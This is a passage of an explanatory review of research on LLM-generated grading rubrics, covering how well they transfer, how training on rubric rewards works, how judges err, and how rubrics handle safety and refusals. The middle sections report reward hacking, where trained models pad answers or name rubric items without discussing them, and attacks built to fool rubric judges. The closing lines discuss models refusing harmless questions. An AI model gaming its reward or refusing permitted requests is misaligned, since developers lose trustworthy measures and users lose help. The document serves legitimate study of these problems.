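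| Fail the expert rubric | Generated | Registering a worse answer | Loss of 40–65% |

Lowering an answer's score on the generated rubric affected its expert score far more than raising it did. Answers changed to fail every generated criterion also lost most of the expert criteria they had met, while those changed to pass every one hardly improved by the physicians' standards. With Opus 5's rubrics, the net gain was just over one in ten of the previously unmet expert criteria, and with Qwen's there was no improvement.

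Scores from all three generators' rubrics correlated moderately with scores from the expert rubrics, and none of the differences between generators was statistically significant. Interventional transfer did show differences. Opus 5's rubrics were clearly better than Qwen's as a guide to improvement, while DeepSeek's registered about 10 percentage points more of the decline than either of the others. Opus 5 had an advantage, however, because it ran at its default reasoning effort and the other two ran at low effort.

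### Why decline transfers better than improvement

Part of the difference is due to the size of the edits. To make an answer fail a whole generated rubric, GPT-5.6 Terra changed 339 words on average and cut the answer to 42% of its original length. To make an answer pass, it changed only 78 words. An answer that has lost more than half its text will score badly on almost any sensible rubric, so a loss of 55% to 70% is less impressive than it sounds.

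Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because a smaller gap remained when Skalnes and colleagues had the model edit for one criterion at a time. These edits took 63 words to fail a generated criterion and 29 to pass one. On the expert rubric, 82% to 87% of the edits to pass a criterion produced no new pass, while 47% to 57% of the edits to fail one produced no new failure.

The generated criteria that the answer already passed were also more similar to the expert rubric than those it failed. On the 0-to-9 similarity scale, the passed criteria averaged about 4.5 against their closest expert criterion, and the failed ones averaged about 3.5. This is probably because GPT-5.6 Terra already includes the points that both a physician and a language model would include, such as recommending urgent care for a suspected clot. The physicians' remaining criteria cover points that this model left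 out, and another model writing a rubric may well omit them too.

This is a problem for GenRubric's reward, which also comes from grading an answer written for one rubric against other rubrics. GenRubric generates all its rubrics, so the reward can be high even when none of them covers what the physicians would add.

Some of the low transfer may be unavoidable. When the model edited an answer to pass one unmet expert criterion, another criterion in the same rubric began to pass only 29% of the time. The physicians' unmet criteria are thus fairly independent of one another, so a generated rubric has to cover many of them separately to help much.

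### Monitoring and improvement

These results are somewhat encouraging for monitoring. If a change to a health chatbot's instructions made its answers much worse, a generated rubric would probably detect the decline. But the case study made answers fail every criterion at once, and real declines can be much subtler, such as one wrong dose in an otherwise unchanged answer.

Even expert rubrics can have trouble detecting a change that small. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests whether medical rubrics separate original answers from versions with planted hallucinations (plausible but false statements). On HealthBench, questions with more criteria produced fewer ties between the two versions (a correlation of −0.31), but the number of criteria had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the scores separated the versions overall. More criteria made the scores more likely to differ, but not more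 likely to be higher for the original answer. For monitoring, writing criteria for the particular errors that matter is therefore better than lengthening the rubric.

The generated rubrics were a poor guide to improving answers. A developer who looked only at the generated score would see the edited answer reach 100% and might conclude that nothing was left to fix. But low transfer in this test doesn't mean that training on generated rubrics will fail. The test made a single minimal edit, while in training a model tries many different answers and can change its general behavior. Experiments that train models on generated rubrics do report gains on expert rubrics.

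The main results also come from one answering model. Skalnes and colleagues found the same asymmetry with most of the other models they tried, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 were exceptions. A developer can't assume that a new model will show the asymmetry.

Models also made all the edits and gave all the verdicts. If the editor overlooks part of a rubric or adds a wrong fact, the measured transfer may be too low even for a good rubric. The procedure compares the edited answer only with the original, so it can't show how many verdicts would have changed after a harmless rewording. Having the model paraphrase each answer without changing its meaning would provide that baseline.

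Finally, Skalnes and colleagues reworded the expert rubrics' penalties as positive requirements and ignored the weights, so a criterion worth 10 points counted the same as one worth 1. The 11% gain from Opus 5's rubrics could therefore come mostly from minor criteria, or it could include the advice that would keep a patient safe.

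## Does training on a generated rubric produce better answers?

Training on generated rubrics usually raises a model's score on physicians' rubrics, but it is less certain that the model's answers get better. When one group graded such a model on a second set of physicians' criteria, it scored less than half what it had before training.

Researchers can compare rubrics by training copies of one model on the same questions with the same settings, changing only the rubric that supplies the reward. They then grade the trained models on a standard that the training didn't use. This takes much more compute than a proxy such as interventional transfer, but it tests whether a rubric helps train a model to give better answers, which is what many developers want rubrics for.

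### How a rubric becomes a reward

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, typically 8 or 16.
2. A judge checks each answer against the question's rubric.
3. The training program combines the verdicts into one reward per answer, usually the weighted score.
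4. It compares each reward with those of the other answers to get an "advantage".
5. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The usual formula for the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four earn the same reward, for instance because they all satisfy the whole rubric, the model learns nothing from that question.

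### Gains on physicians' rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions using several different rewards. They then graded each version on 1,000 other HealthBench questions with the physicians' rubrics:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
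| Generated rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

The generated rubric did about as well as the physicians' when its writer had seen a reference answer. When the writer hadn't seen one, the rubric was no better than showing the reference answer to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues call even this weaker rubric significantly better, but a difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 questions is too small to support that.

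In a larger experiment with 20,000 medical questions, the researchers also tried a generic rubric, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. The researchers attribute this to generic criteria missing what each question requires. By contrast, Eval-Skill's fixed instructions beat tailored criteria when used for judging.

GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers in this experiment, so a trained model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o mini's errors would appear to have improved. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its science questions are multiple-choice. Training on science rubrics raised GPQA-Diamond scores by up to 7%, in relative terms, over training on ratings the judge gave without a rubric.

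Shen and colleagues trained two models on everyday chatbot conversations using RRD's rubrics. The reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier kinds of rubric. These percentages are hard to interpret because a stricter rubric leaves more room for improvement. A reward that starts at 0.3 can more than triple, while one that starts at 0.8 can rise by at most 25%. Both models also improved on HealthBench Hard and on BiGGen Bench, a general benchmark, which is more informative.

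Tkachenko and colleagues compared RRD with Rubricon. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions, once with each method's rubrics, and graded both versions on 500 other questions with the physicians' rubrics. The model trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.739 and the one trained on RRD's scored 0.708, a difference of 0.0315 (95% confidence interval 0.0207 to 0.0427). The original model had scored about 0.61, so training on either set of rubrics raised the score by more than the difference between the two trained models.

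Two other judges regraded the same answers and also put Rubricon ahead, by 0.027 and 0.035. However, the confidence interval reflects only variation between questions, and a second training run could give a noticeably different result. Both generators received a physician-written example answer to each question, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would perform without expert help.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of about 110,000 questions with generated rubrics and reports an even higher score. Several models write criteria for each question, a model merges them, and a final step adds harder criteria based on what separates two excellent answers. Li and colleagues first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate answers that scored well on these rubrics, which raised its HealthBench score from 22.8 to 44.4. Reinforcement learning then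 raised it to 69.3, above the 67.2 they list for GPT-5.

The researchers took GPT-5's score from published reports and didn't regrade its answers. In Tkachenko and colleagues' experiment, changing the judge moved the scores of identical answers by up to 17 points on the same scale, so a lead of 2.1 points means little. The lead also doesn't suggest that the smaller model is generally as capable as GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, the version trained for science scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7.

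Another of their experiments is better evidence for the rubrics. They took the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote new rubrics for them, and trained the same base model with each set of rubrics. The new rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1.

### Why a higher score can mislead

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to raise its reward without doing what its developers wanted. The model may exploit the judge's mistakes, or it may actually satisfy the rubric while getting worse at something the rubric omits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that deliberately produces the first kind by giving the judge known biases.

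In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical questions and regularly tested it on HealthBench Hard. GPT-4o mini, the judge that supplied the training rewards, gave it steadily higher scores, up to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge using the same physician rubrics, gave it at most 31.2%, and the scores from Sonnet fell after about 240 steps. A developer who saw only GPT-4o mini's scores would have kept training while the answers got worse.

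Yang and colleagues leave out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. With about half left out, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. The highest score during training hardly changed, so stopping the original run at its peak would have worked about as well.

A better judge doesn't solve the second problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that even with a strong training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The researchers blame rubrics that mostly check whether an answer contains particular content and omit important faults.

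### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this reversal in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, adding up the criteria in the usual way, and graded it with two sets of physicians' criteria from HealthBench. The first set contains criteria written for each conversation and measures what they call coverage, the score that most papers report. The second, HealthBench Consensus, measures what they call appropriateness, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

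Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It fell in all three training runs and in a larger model with 8 billion parameters. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in text.

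These grades came from a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though it agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another. The size of the fall depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8 under a judge from the same family as the training judge, but from 33.7 to 14.4 under GPT-5.6-luna. Without any rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs where it reached a consistent verdict, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

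To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |
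| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |

For example, if a rubric for the swollen calf question had a criterion about compression stockings, an answer might satisfy it just by mentioning them. Deleting an answer's most important advice changed the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did. An answer could therefore lose its main recommendation, mention one more item, and earn a higher reward.

Adding substantial material that the user hadn't asked for also raised the medical reward, by 22.7 points. In science, naming items didn't raise the reward, because the criteria required things like derivations, but adding substantial unrequested material did. On a separate set of general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. It rose by 16.0 in writing, so training on a summed rubric doesn't always make answers worse.

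### Grouping the criteria

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, makes it harder for easy criteria to compensate for an important one. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if the answer complies with everything in it:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. An answer complies with a penalty criterion by avoiding the fault it describes. $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of the group's weights.

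In the calf example, one group might contain same-day assessment and the ambulance warning (7 + 5 = 12), and another might contain asking about risk factors and not recommending massage (3 + 6 = 9). Answer A omits the warning and recommends massage, so it fails both groups. It loses the credit it had for asking about surgery, and its score drops from 0.27 to 0. Answer B passes only the first group, so its score drops from 0.80 to 12/21, or 0.57.

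ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, grouping the original criteria removed the gain from naming an item (−0.3). With ProRubric's failure clauses, recommending an unnecessary test lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with each reward:

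| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria added up, plus one about appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark from the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus the criterion about appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

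Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss. In medicine, however, ProRubric did no better than having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. This simpler method was also the best overall in *Rubrics as Rewards*. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, recovering 7.5 points compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler methods.

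*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the main fault is adding up the criteria, while Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing ones. The table's results support both explanations. Adding one criterion, which requires the answer to stick to the question and suit the user, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points without changing how the criteria were combined. Grouping the criteria raised it by 8.9 points. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it resembles the consensus criteria used for grading. That resemblance makes the test generous, but it also suggests that the original rubrics lacked something physicians consider important.

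None of these models regained the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1. Training the same model to imitate answers that RubricHub had selected as the best of six by rubric score raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Imitation may be safer because the model never searches for weaknesses in the rubric, but some of the gain may come from the quality of the answers, which other models wrote. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond also fell by 5 points, and by 12 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

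The main results for Rubricon and RubricHub are coverage scores, so they could hide a similar loss. But gains from rubric rewards can persist under other forms of grading. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) changed only the reward of a system that retrieves information to answer questions. Adding a rubric based on experts' guidance raised the system's scores even from two judges that were given a reference answer but no rubric. This is a stronger test than another rubric score, although the rubric had expert input and the questions had reference answers, which many requests for advice don't have.

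### Testing a rubric before training

The editing test above can expose a bad incentive without any training. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) propose a broader audit of a rubric together with the judge that applies it, and they use it on generic rubrics. The audit checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether judges apply them consistently, whether the scores predict human preferences, and how easily an answer can exploit the rubric.

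For the last check, one model reads a criterion and writes an answer designed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores the answer, and another model, which isn't shown the score or the method of attack, decides whether the answer is an exploit. The "verified fool rate" is the share of attempts that get a high score and are confirmed as exploits.

Roy and colleagues tested six sources of rubrics, and none was best on every measure. AgentEval's rubrics produced the most agreement between judges. Auto-Rubric's were the best at predicting preferences, with 68.7% accuracy, and the hardest to exploit, though attacks on its criteria still succeeded 30% of the time. Preference data consist of ordinary answers, so predicting preferences well can't show how a rubric will handle answers written to exploit it.

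Roy and colleagues address the two problems separately. Dropping criteria that didn't favour the preferred answers raised their own rubrics' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. They also rewrote the criteria to make them harder to exploit, for example by stating what the judge shouldn't reward. This lowered the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. More than a third of the attacks still worked, and training gives a model many more chances to find one that works. Each run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* generated about 150,000 answers.

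## How much of the error comes from the judge and not the rubric?

On RubricBench, even the best judges reach only about 85% accuracy with human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to ambiguity in some of the preferences and to judges misapplying correct criteria. Their data suggest that the judge matters much less than the rubric.

### Separating the two

An experimenter can separate the two by changing only the judge and then only the rubric. The 100 RubricBench pairs that people also judged allow both comparisons:

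| Rubric | People apply it | Gemini applies it | Cost of using the model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 92% | 83% | 9 points |
| Written by Gemini | 61% | 54% | 7 points |
| Cost of the generated rubric | 31 points | 29 points | |

People using human rubrics still got 8% of the pairs wrong, and a better model judge might not fix those errors. With only 100 pairs, a difference of 7 to 9 points could be partly due to chance.

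The judge matters more when it is weak. On the full benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored about 12 points lower than Gemini 3 Flash with the same human rubrics. The grading procedure also matters. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.6% when it applied the human rubrics with CheckEval's procedure and 85.3% with OpenRubrics' procedure. An experiment that changes both the rubric and the procedure can't show which one helped.

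People who check a sample of the judge's work should grade individual criteria as well as choose the better answer, because the judge can choose correctly despite getting several criteria wrong. The sample also needs enough difficult criteria, since agreement on a criterion that almost every answer passes is weak evidence of the judge's reliability. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measures agreement between repeated verdicts by the same judge and reports it separately for criteria that between 10% and 90% of sampled answers pass.

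### Four ways to misapply a rubric

Zhang and colleagues identify four execution errors and illustrate each with a case. In one, the judge treats a requirement as optional. A user needs code that keeps randomly placed planets apart, and the rubric requires a complete replacement for an existing function. The judge notes that one answer fails this requirement because it supplies only a patch, but still picks it for its better explanation.

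Judges also reweight criteria. One rubric requires a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The first answer is a screenplay about a fictional player. The second names a real quarterback but places him in college football, and it isn't a screenplay. The judge finds that both fail the NFL requirement and chooses the first because it counts four of the five criteria as met.

In another case, two answers about hydration both meet every criterion. The rubric has no rule for ties, so the judge adds its own and picks the answer it rates as a better fit with healthy drinking habits.

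The last error is failing to reject an answer that should be rejected. In one example, the task is to convert every SQL query into a MongoDB query. One answer attempts the conversion but doesn't compile, while the other compiles but has only comments where the conversion code should be. The judge picks the second because it compiles, even though it fails the criteria about the conversion.

Only the planets case is clearly the judge's fault. A judge that counts the criteria an answer meets is computing the usual score with equal weights, and the human rubrics don't assign weights. The hydration rubric can't separate the two answers, and a test that requires choosing one of two answers doesn't let the judge reject both. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that explicit weights and a distinction between hard and soft requirements would help. So some of what they call execution error comes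 from gaps in the rubric or from the test format.

### Accuracy on single criteria

A more direct test is to give the judge one answer and one criterion, then compare its verdict with a person's. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,458 criteria on long research reports and records of coding agents at work. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the answer meets and its accuracy on criteria the answer fails, so guessing scores 50%.

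Of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding (89.4%). Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people. But Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the criteria, those that were ambiguous or impossible to check, and a newly generated rubric may still contain such criteria.

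In their example, the judge makes an error that is easy to miss. A coding assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys or mention that rule. When it refuses to paste a key, it explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion requires the assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge passes the response because it kept the key secret, even though the refusal revealed the rule.

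Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, concentrated on disputed cases. They had four models check answers against whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which the four agreed. The models then considered each disputed criterion on its own, and those they now agreed on went into an easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the four models' arguments, and a criterion went into a hard set if those two reached the same verdict.

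GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy set but 56.0% on the hard one, little better than guessing. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it had helped to set the labels. People who checked 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85% of them, so it is hard to say how much better a judge could do. These figures understate how well judges do on ordinary criteria, because Pan and colleagues had removed most of the easy ones.

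Checking one criterion at a time worked better than checking the whole list at once. GPT-4.1, reasoning before each verdict, scored 82.2% when it checked criteria one at a time and 70.4% when it checked whole checklists. The benchmark favours the first method, though, because it contains only criteria on which models disagreed when they read whole checklists. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three judges both ways on other data and reached the same conclusions with each method.

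The choice of judge can change a published score. Pan and colleagues had three LLM judges grade the same answers from one small model. When the judges graded the whole checklist at once without reasoning, GPT-4o judged that the answers met 80% of the criteria, and GPT-5.1 judged that they met 55%. When the judges checked each criterion separately, with reasoning, the range across the three fell from 25 points to 12.

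### How small errors add up

If a judge errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of criteria, independently each time, the chance that all $n$ of its verdicts on an answer are right is

$$P(\text{all right}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The table gives this chance for rubrics of 11 criteria, the median in HealthBench, and 32, the average length of Rubricon's finished rubrics:

| Number of criteria | 2% error | 5% error | 10% error |
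|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 80% | 57% | 31% |
| 32 | 52% | 19% | 3% |

A judge that is 95% accurate on each criterion makes at least one mistake on most answers when the rubric has 32 criteria. Each mistake changes the score less than it would on a short rubric, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but the remaining error can still change a ranking. Suppose answer A meets 26 of 32 equally weighted criteria and answer B meets 24. With a 5% error rate, the judge scores A higher 78% of the time, scores them equally 13% of the time, and scores B higher 9% of the time.

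In practice, errors on different criteria aren't independent. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that when criteria depend on one another, one early error spreads to later criteria and multiplies the lost points. If a judge misreads which drug an answer recommends, it may also get the criteria about dose and side effects wrong.

A judge can also wrongly reject criteria more often than it wrongly accepts them, or the reverse, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares systems that check the work of AI agents. On one benchmark, two of them had F1 scores too close to separate, but one wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria than the other each time it graded the whole set. Wrong rejections lower scores, while wrong acceptances can reward a model in training for answers that fail the rubric.

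Repeating the grading removes only the errors that vary between runs. Tkachenko and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed with one another on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. This makes its scores reproducible but not necessarily correct, since a judge that misapplies a criterion the same way every time is also consistent.

### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

A verdict should depend on both the answer and the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the criterion alone could predict it. Four small models answered HealthBench's questions, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each answer against the physicians' criteria. The researchers then trained a classifier on 80% of a set of about 43,000 criteria and Qwen's verdicts, without giving it the questions or the answers, and tested it on the rest.

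The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers. Balanced accuracy is the right measure for such lopsided verdicts because always guessing the more common one could be right 89% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.50. The recall figures in the same results don't fit this range and may imply 0.70 to 0.80 instead, which is still far above chance. The classifier also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a set of rubrics for research reports.

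If wording influences the judge, it could distort comparisons between rubrics. Bagaria and colleagues found that words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that Qwen judged unmet. Suppose an expert writes "Advises medical assessment the same day" and a model writes "Does not fail to advise medical assessment the same day". The two mean the same, but if negative wording makes the judge more likely to answer "not met", the generated rubric will give lower scores. It may also be worse at separating good answers from bad ones, and an experimenter could wrongly attribute these results to the rubric's content.

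However, even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. Most answers will meet "recommends seeing a doctor", and few will give an exact dose for an unusual drug. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would be a useful control. If it predicted those equally well, the predictability would probably come from how hard the criteria are to meet and not from a bias in the judge.

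Bagaria and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as the cause of the errors by having a model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one that met the criterion and one that violated it. Qwen's verdict changed in the right direction only 37.7% of the time and in the wrong direction 17.8%. Coin tosses would give 25% for each, so Qwen did only slightly better than chance.

They also reversed the criterion and kept the answer the same. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. This result is harder to interpret, because an answer can fail both versions. If the original criterion is "recommends antibiotics" and the reversed one is "advises against antibiotics", an answer that doesn't mention antibiotics meets neither. Qwen judged both versions unmet for 82.4% of the first model's answers, and some of those verdicts may have been correct.

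These results show that a small judge can largely ignore the answer, but current frontier judges may not, since Qwen2.5-7B scored only 65% even on RubricEval's easy set. An experimenter can test a stronger judge by paraphrasing both rubrics into the same style and seeing whether the scores change.

### Errors that judges share

Researchers often check a result by grading the answers again with another judge, as Tkachenko and colleagues did for Rubricon. Regrading can reveal mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that all the judges share.

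Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. They used 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, all with human verdicts. They then checked how the LLM judges ruled on the 84 graded-scale mistakes in which Jev was most confident. The LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

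Combining judges therefore helped little. A panel that took the median verdict was never significantly better than its most accurate member. Letting a decision model settle the cases where its confidence was high and passing the rest to a cheaper LLM judge gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cutoff using the test data. More expensive models from the same companies repeated most of the cheaper models' errors.

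Some of these apparent errors may be problems with the labels. In the data where several people rated each answer, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases the raters disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that raters followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. If so, the judges may all be applying the same incomplete criteria in the same way, and a clearer rubric would help more than another judge.

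### Fixing the criteria and demanding evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter grading procedure called RULERS. A model first turns a human rubric into a detailed checklist, which RULERS uses unchanged for every answer. The judge marks each item absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. RULERS then checks that evidence against the rules for that type of item. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the scale the human scorers used.

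The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with human scores and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On a set of student essays, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.46 when it read the rubric and gave a mark, and 0.71 with RULERS. Applying the statistical adjustment from RULERS to the original marks raised the kappa from 0.46 to 0.54, so the adjustment explains about a third of the gain. RULERS also did better on a second set of essays and on descriptions generated from data, but with Llama models it did worse than another checklist method on summaries.

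The benefit of requiring the judge to quote evidence is less certain. Agreement on the first set of essays fell from 0.71 to 0.68 without this requirement, a drop within the margin of error. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the answer, but not that it justifies the verdict. In the hidden-instruction case, the judge could have quoted the refusal accurately and still passed the assistant.

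RULERS is also easier to use with a generic rubric than with instance-specific ones, because Hong and colleagues fit the adjustment separately for each task, using answers that people have already scored. A rubric written for a single medical question will rarely come with 200 scored answers. Hong and colleagues also didn't test RULERS on medical or safety questions.

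## Why do generated rubrics fail on safety judgements?

Generated rubrics did worst, and human rubrics did best, on the safety part of RubricBench. Judges using generated rubrics picked the right answer only 25% to 39% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and 89% to 95% for judges using human rubrics. The most likely reason is that the generated rubrics reward doing what the user asked, so judges mark down answers that rightly refuse.

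### The safety results

Zhang and colleagues give safety results for three prompted judges. Where a cell has several figures, each comes from a different method of writing or applying the rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.9% | 31.3%, 35.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 33.8% | 31.3%, 32.5%, 38.8% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 25.3%, 28.8%, 28.8% | 88.8%, 91.2%, 91.3% |

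Some models trained specifically to judge did better without any rubric. FARE scored 63.6%, RM-R1 60.0% and Nemotron-BRRM 58.8%, although five other trained judges and reward models scored between 30.0% and 48.8%.

When DeepSeek used a rubric it had generated itself, its accuracy on general chat rose from 26.5% to 61.3%, but its accuracy on safety fell slightly, to 31.3%. Generated rubrics didn't fix the low safety scores of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, but they can't have caused them either, since both models did just as badly without a rubric.

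Accuracy this far below 50% means the judge's standard reliably favours the worse answer. In one case from the paper, a user asks for a story that describes a real celebrity's body in lurid detail, which the annotators considered fetishistic. One answer writes the story and the other declines. The human rubric requires a refusal, an explanation that the request is inappropriate, and a brief and respectful tone. The generated rubric checks for dialogue, sensory detail and every plot point the user requested. The refusal can't meet any of these criteria, so it loses. A more careful judge wouldn't fix this, because it would only apply the wrong rubric more consistently.

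### How strong is this evidence?

Safety makes up 7% of RubricBench, or about 80 pairs. An accuracy of 31% on 80 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the differences between the rubric generators mean little. The best generator, at 38.8%, is barely distinguishable from guessing. But the gap of more than 50 points between generated and human rubrics is too large to be explained by sampling error.

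The selection of pairs is a bigger concern. RubricBench favours pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more polished, and a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces, so the benchmark probably includes many pairs in which refusing was right and few in which it was needless. If so, a rubric that always required a refusal could score very well on these 80 pairs, and the human rubrics' 95% score is weak evidence that they would catch an overcautious answer.

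Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often lack the safety awareness to propose refusal criteria themselves, but their prompts make this hard to establish. The rubric-writing prompt in the paper describes the model as an expert in instruction following and asks it to turn every part of the user's request into a check. The prompt for judging without a rubric also asks which assistant follows the user's instructions better. Neither mentions safety. A model that followed the rubric-writing prompt exactly would write something like the celebrity rubric, even if it would have refused the request itself. The other rubric methods have their own prompts, so this may not be the whole explanation. Adding a safety policy to the generator's prompt and rerunning the same pairs would be a simple control.

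Results from less filtered data are mixed. In Yue and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B lost much of its safety accuracy when it used its own rubrics, but GPT-OSS-120B lost little in Sun and colleagues' tests. Generated rubrics can lower accuracy on safety questions outside RubricBench, but how much depends on the model and its instructions.

### The standard is missing from the prompt

A generator can copy a user's explicit demands into the rubric, but safety criteria often depend on the chatbot operator's policy, which the user's message doesn't contain. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, point out that accurate journalism may require descriptions of violence that a general-purpose chatbot would restrict, and that a question about alcohol can be ordinary in one country and unacceptable in another.

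RubricBench's annotators filled this gap with their own view of what a chatbot should do. Another provider might reasonably allow the celebrity story as grotesque comedy. A generated rubric that allowed it would count as wrong on the benchmark, even though it would be right for that provider.

### Refusing too much

Adding "refuses the request" to every safety rubric would fix the celebrity case but would also reward refusals of harmless questions. Models already refuse some harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because they resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models are more likely to refuse a harmless question the closer its meaning is to the cues they have learned to refuse.

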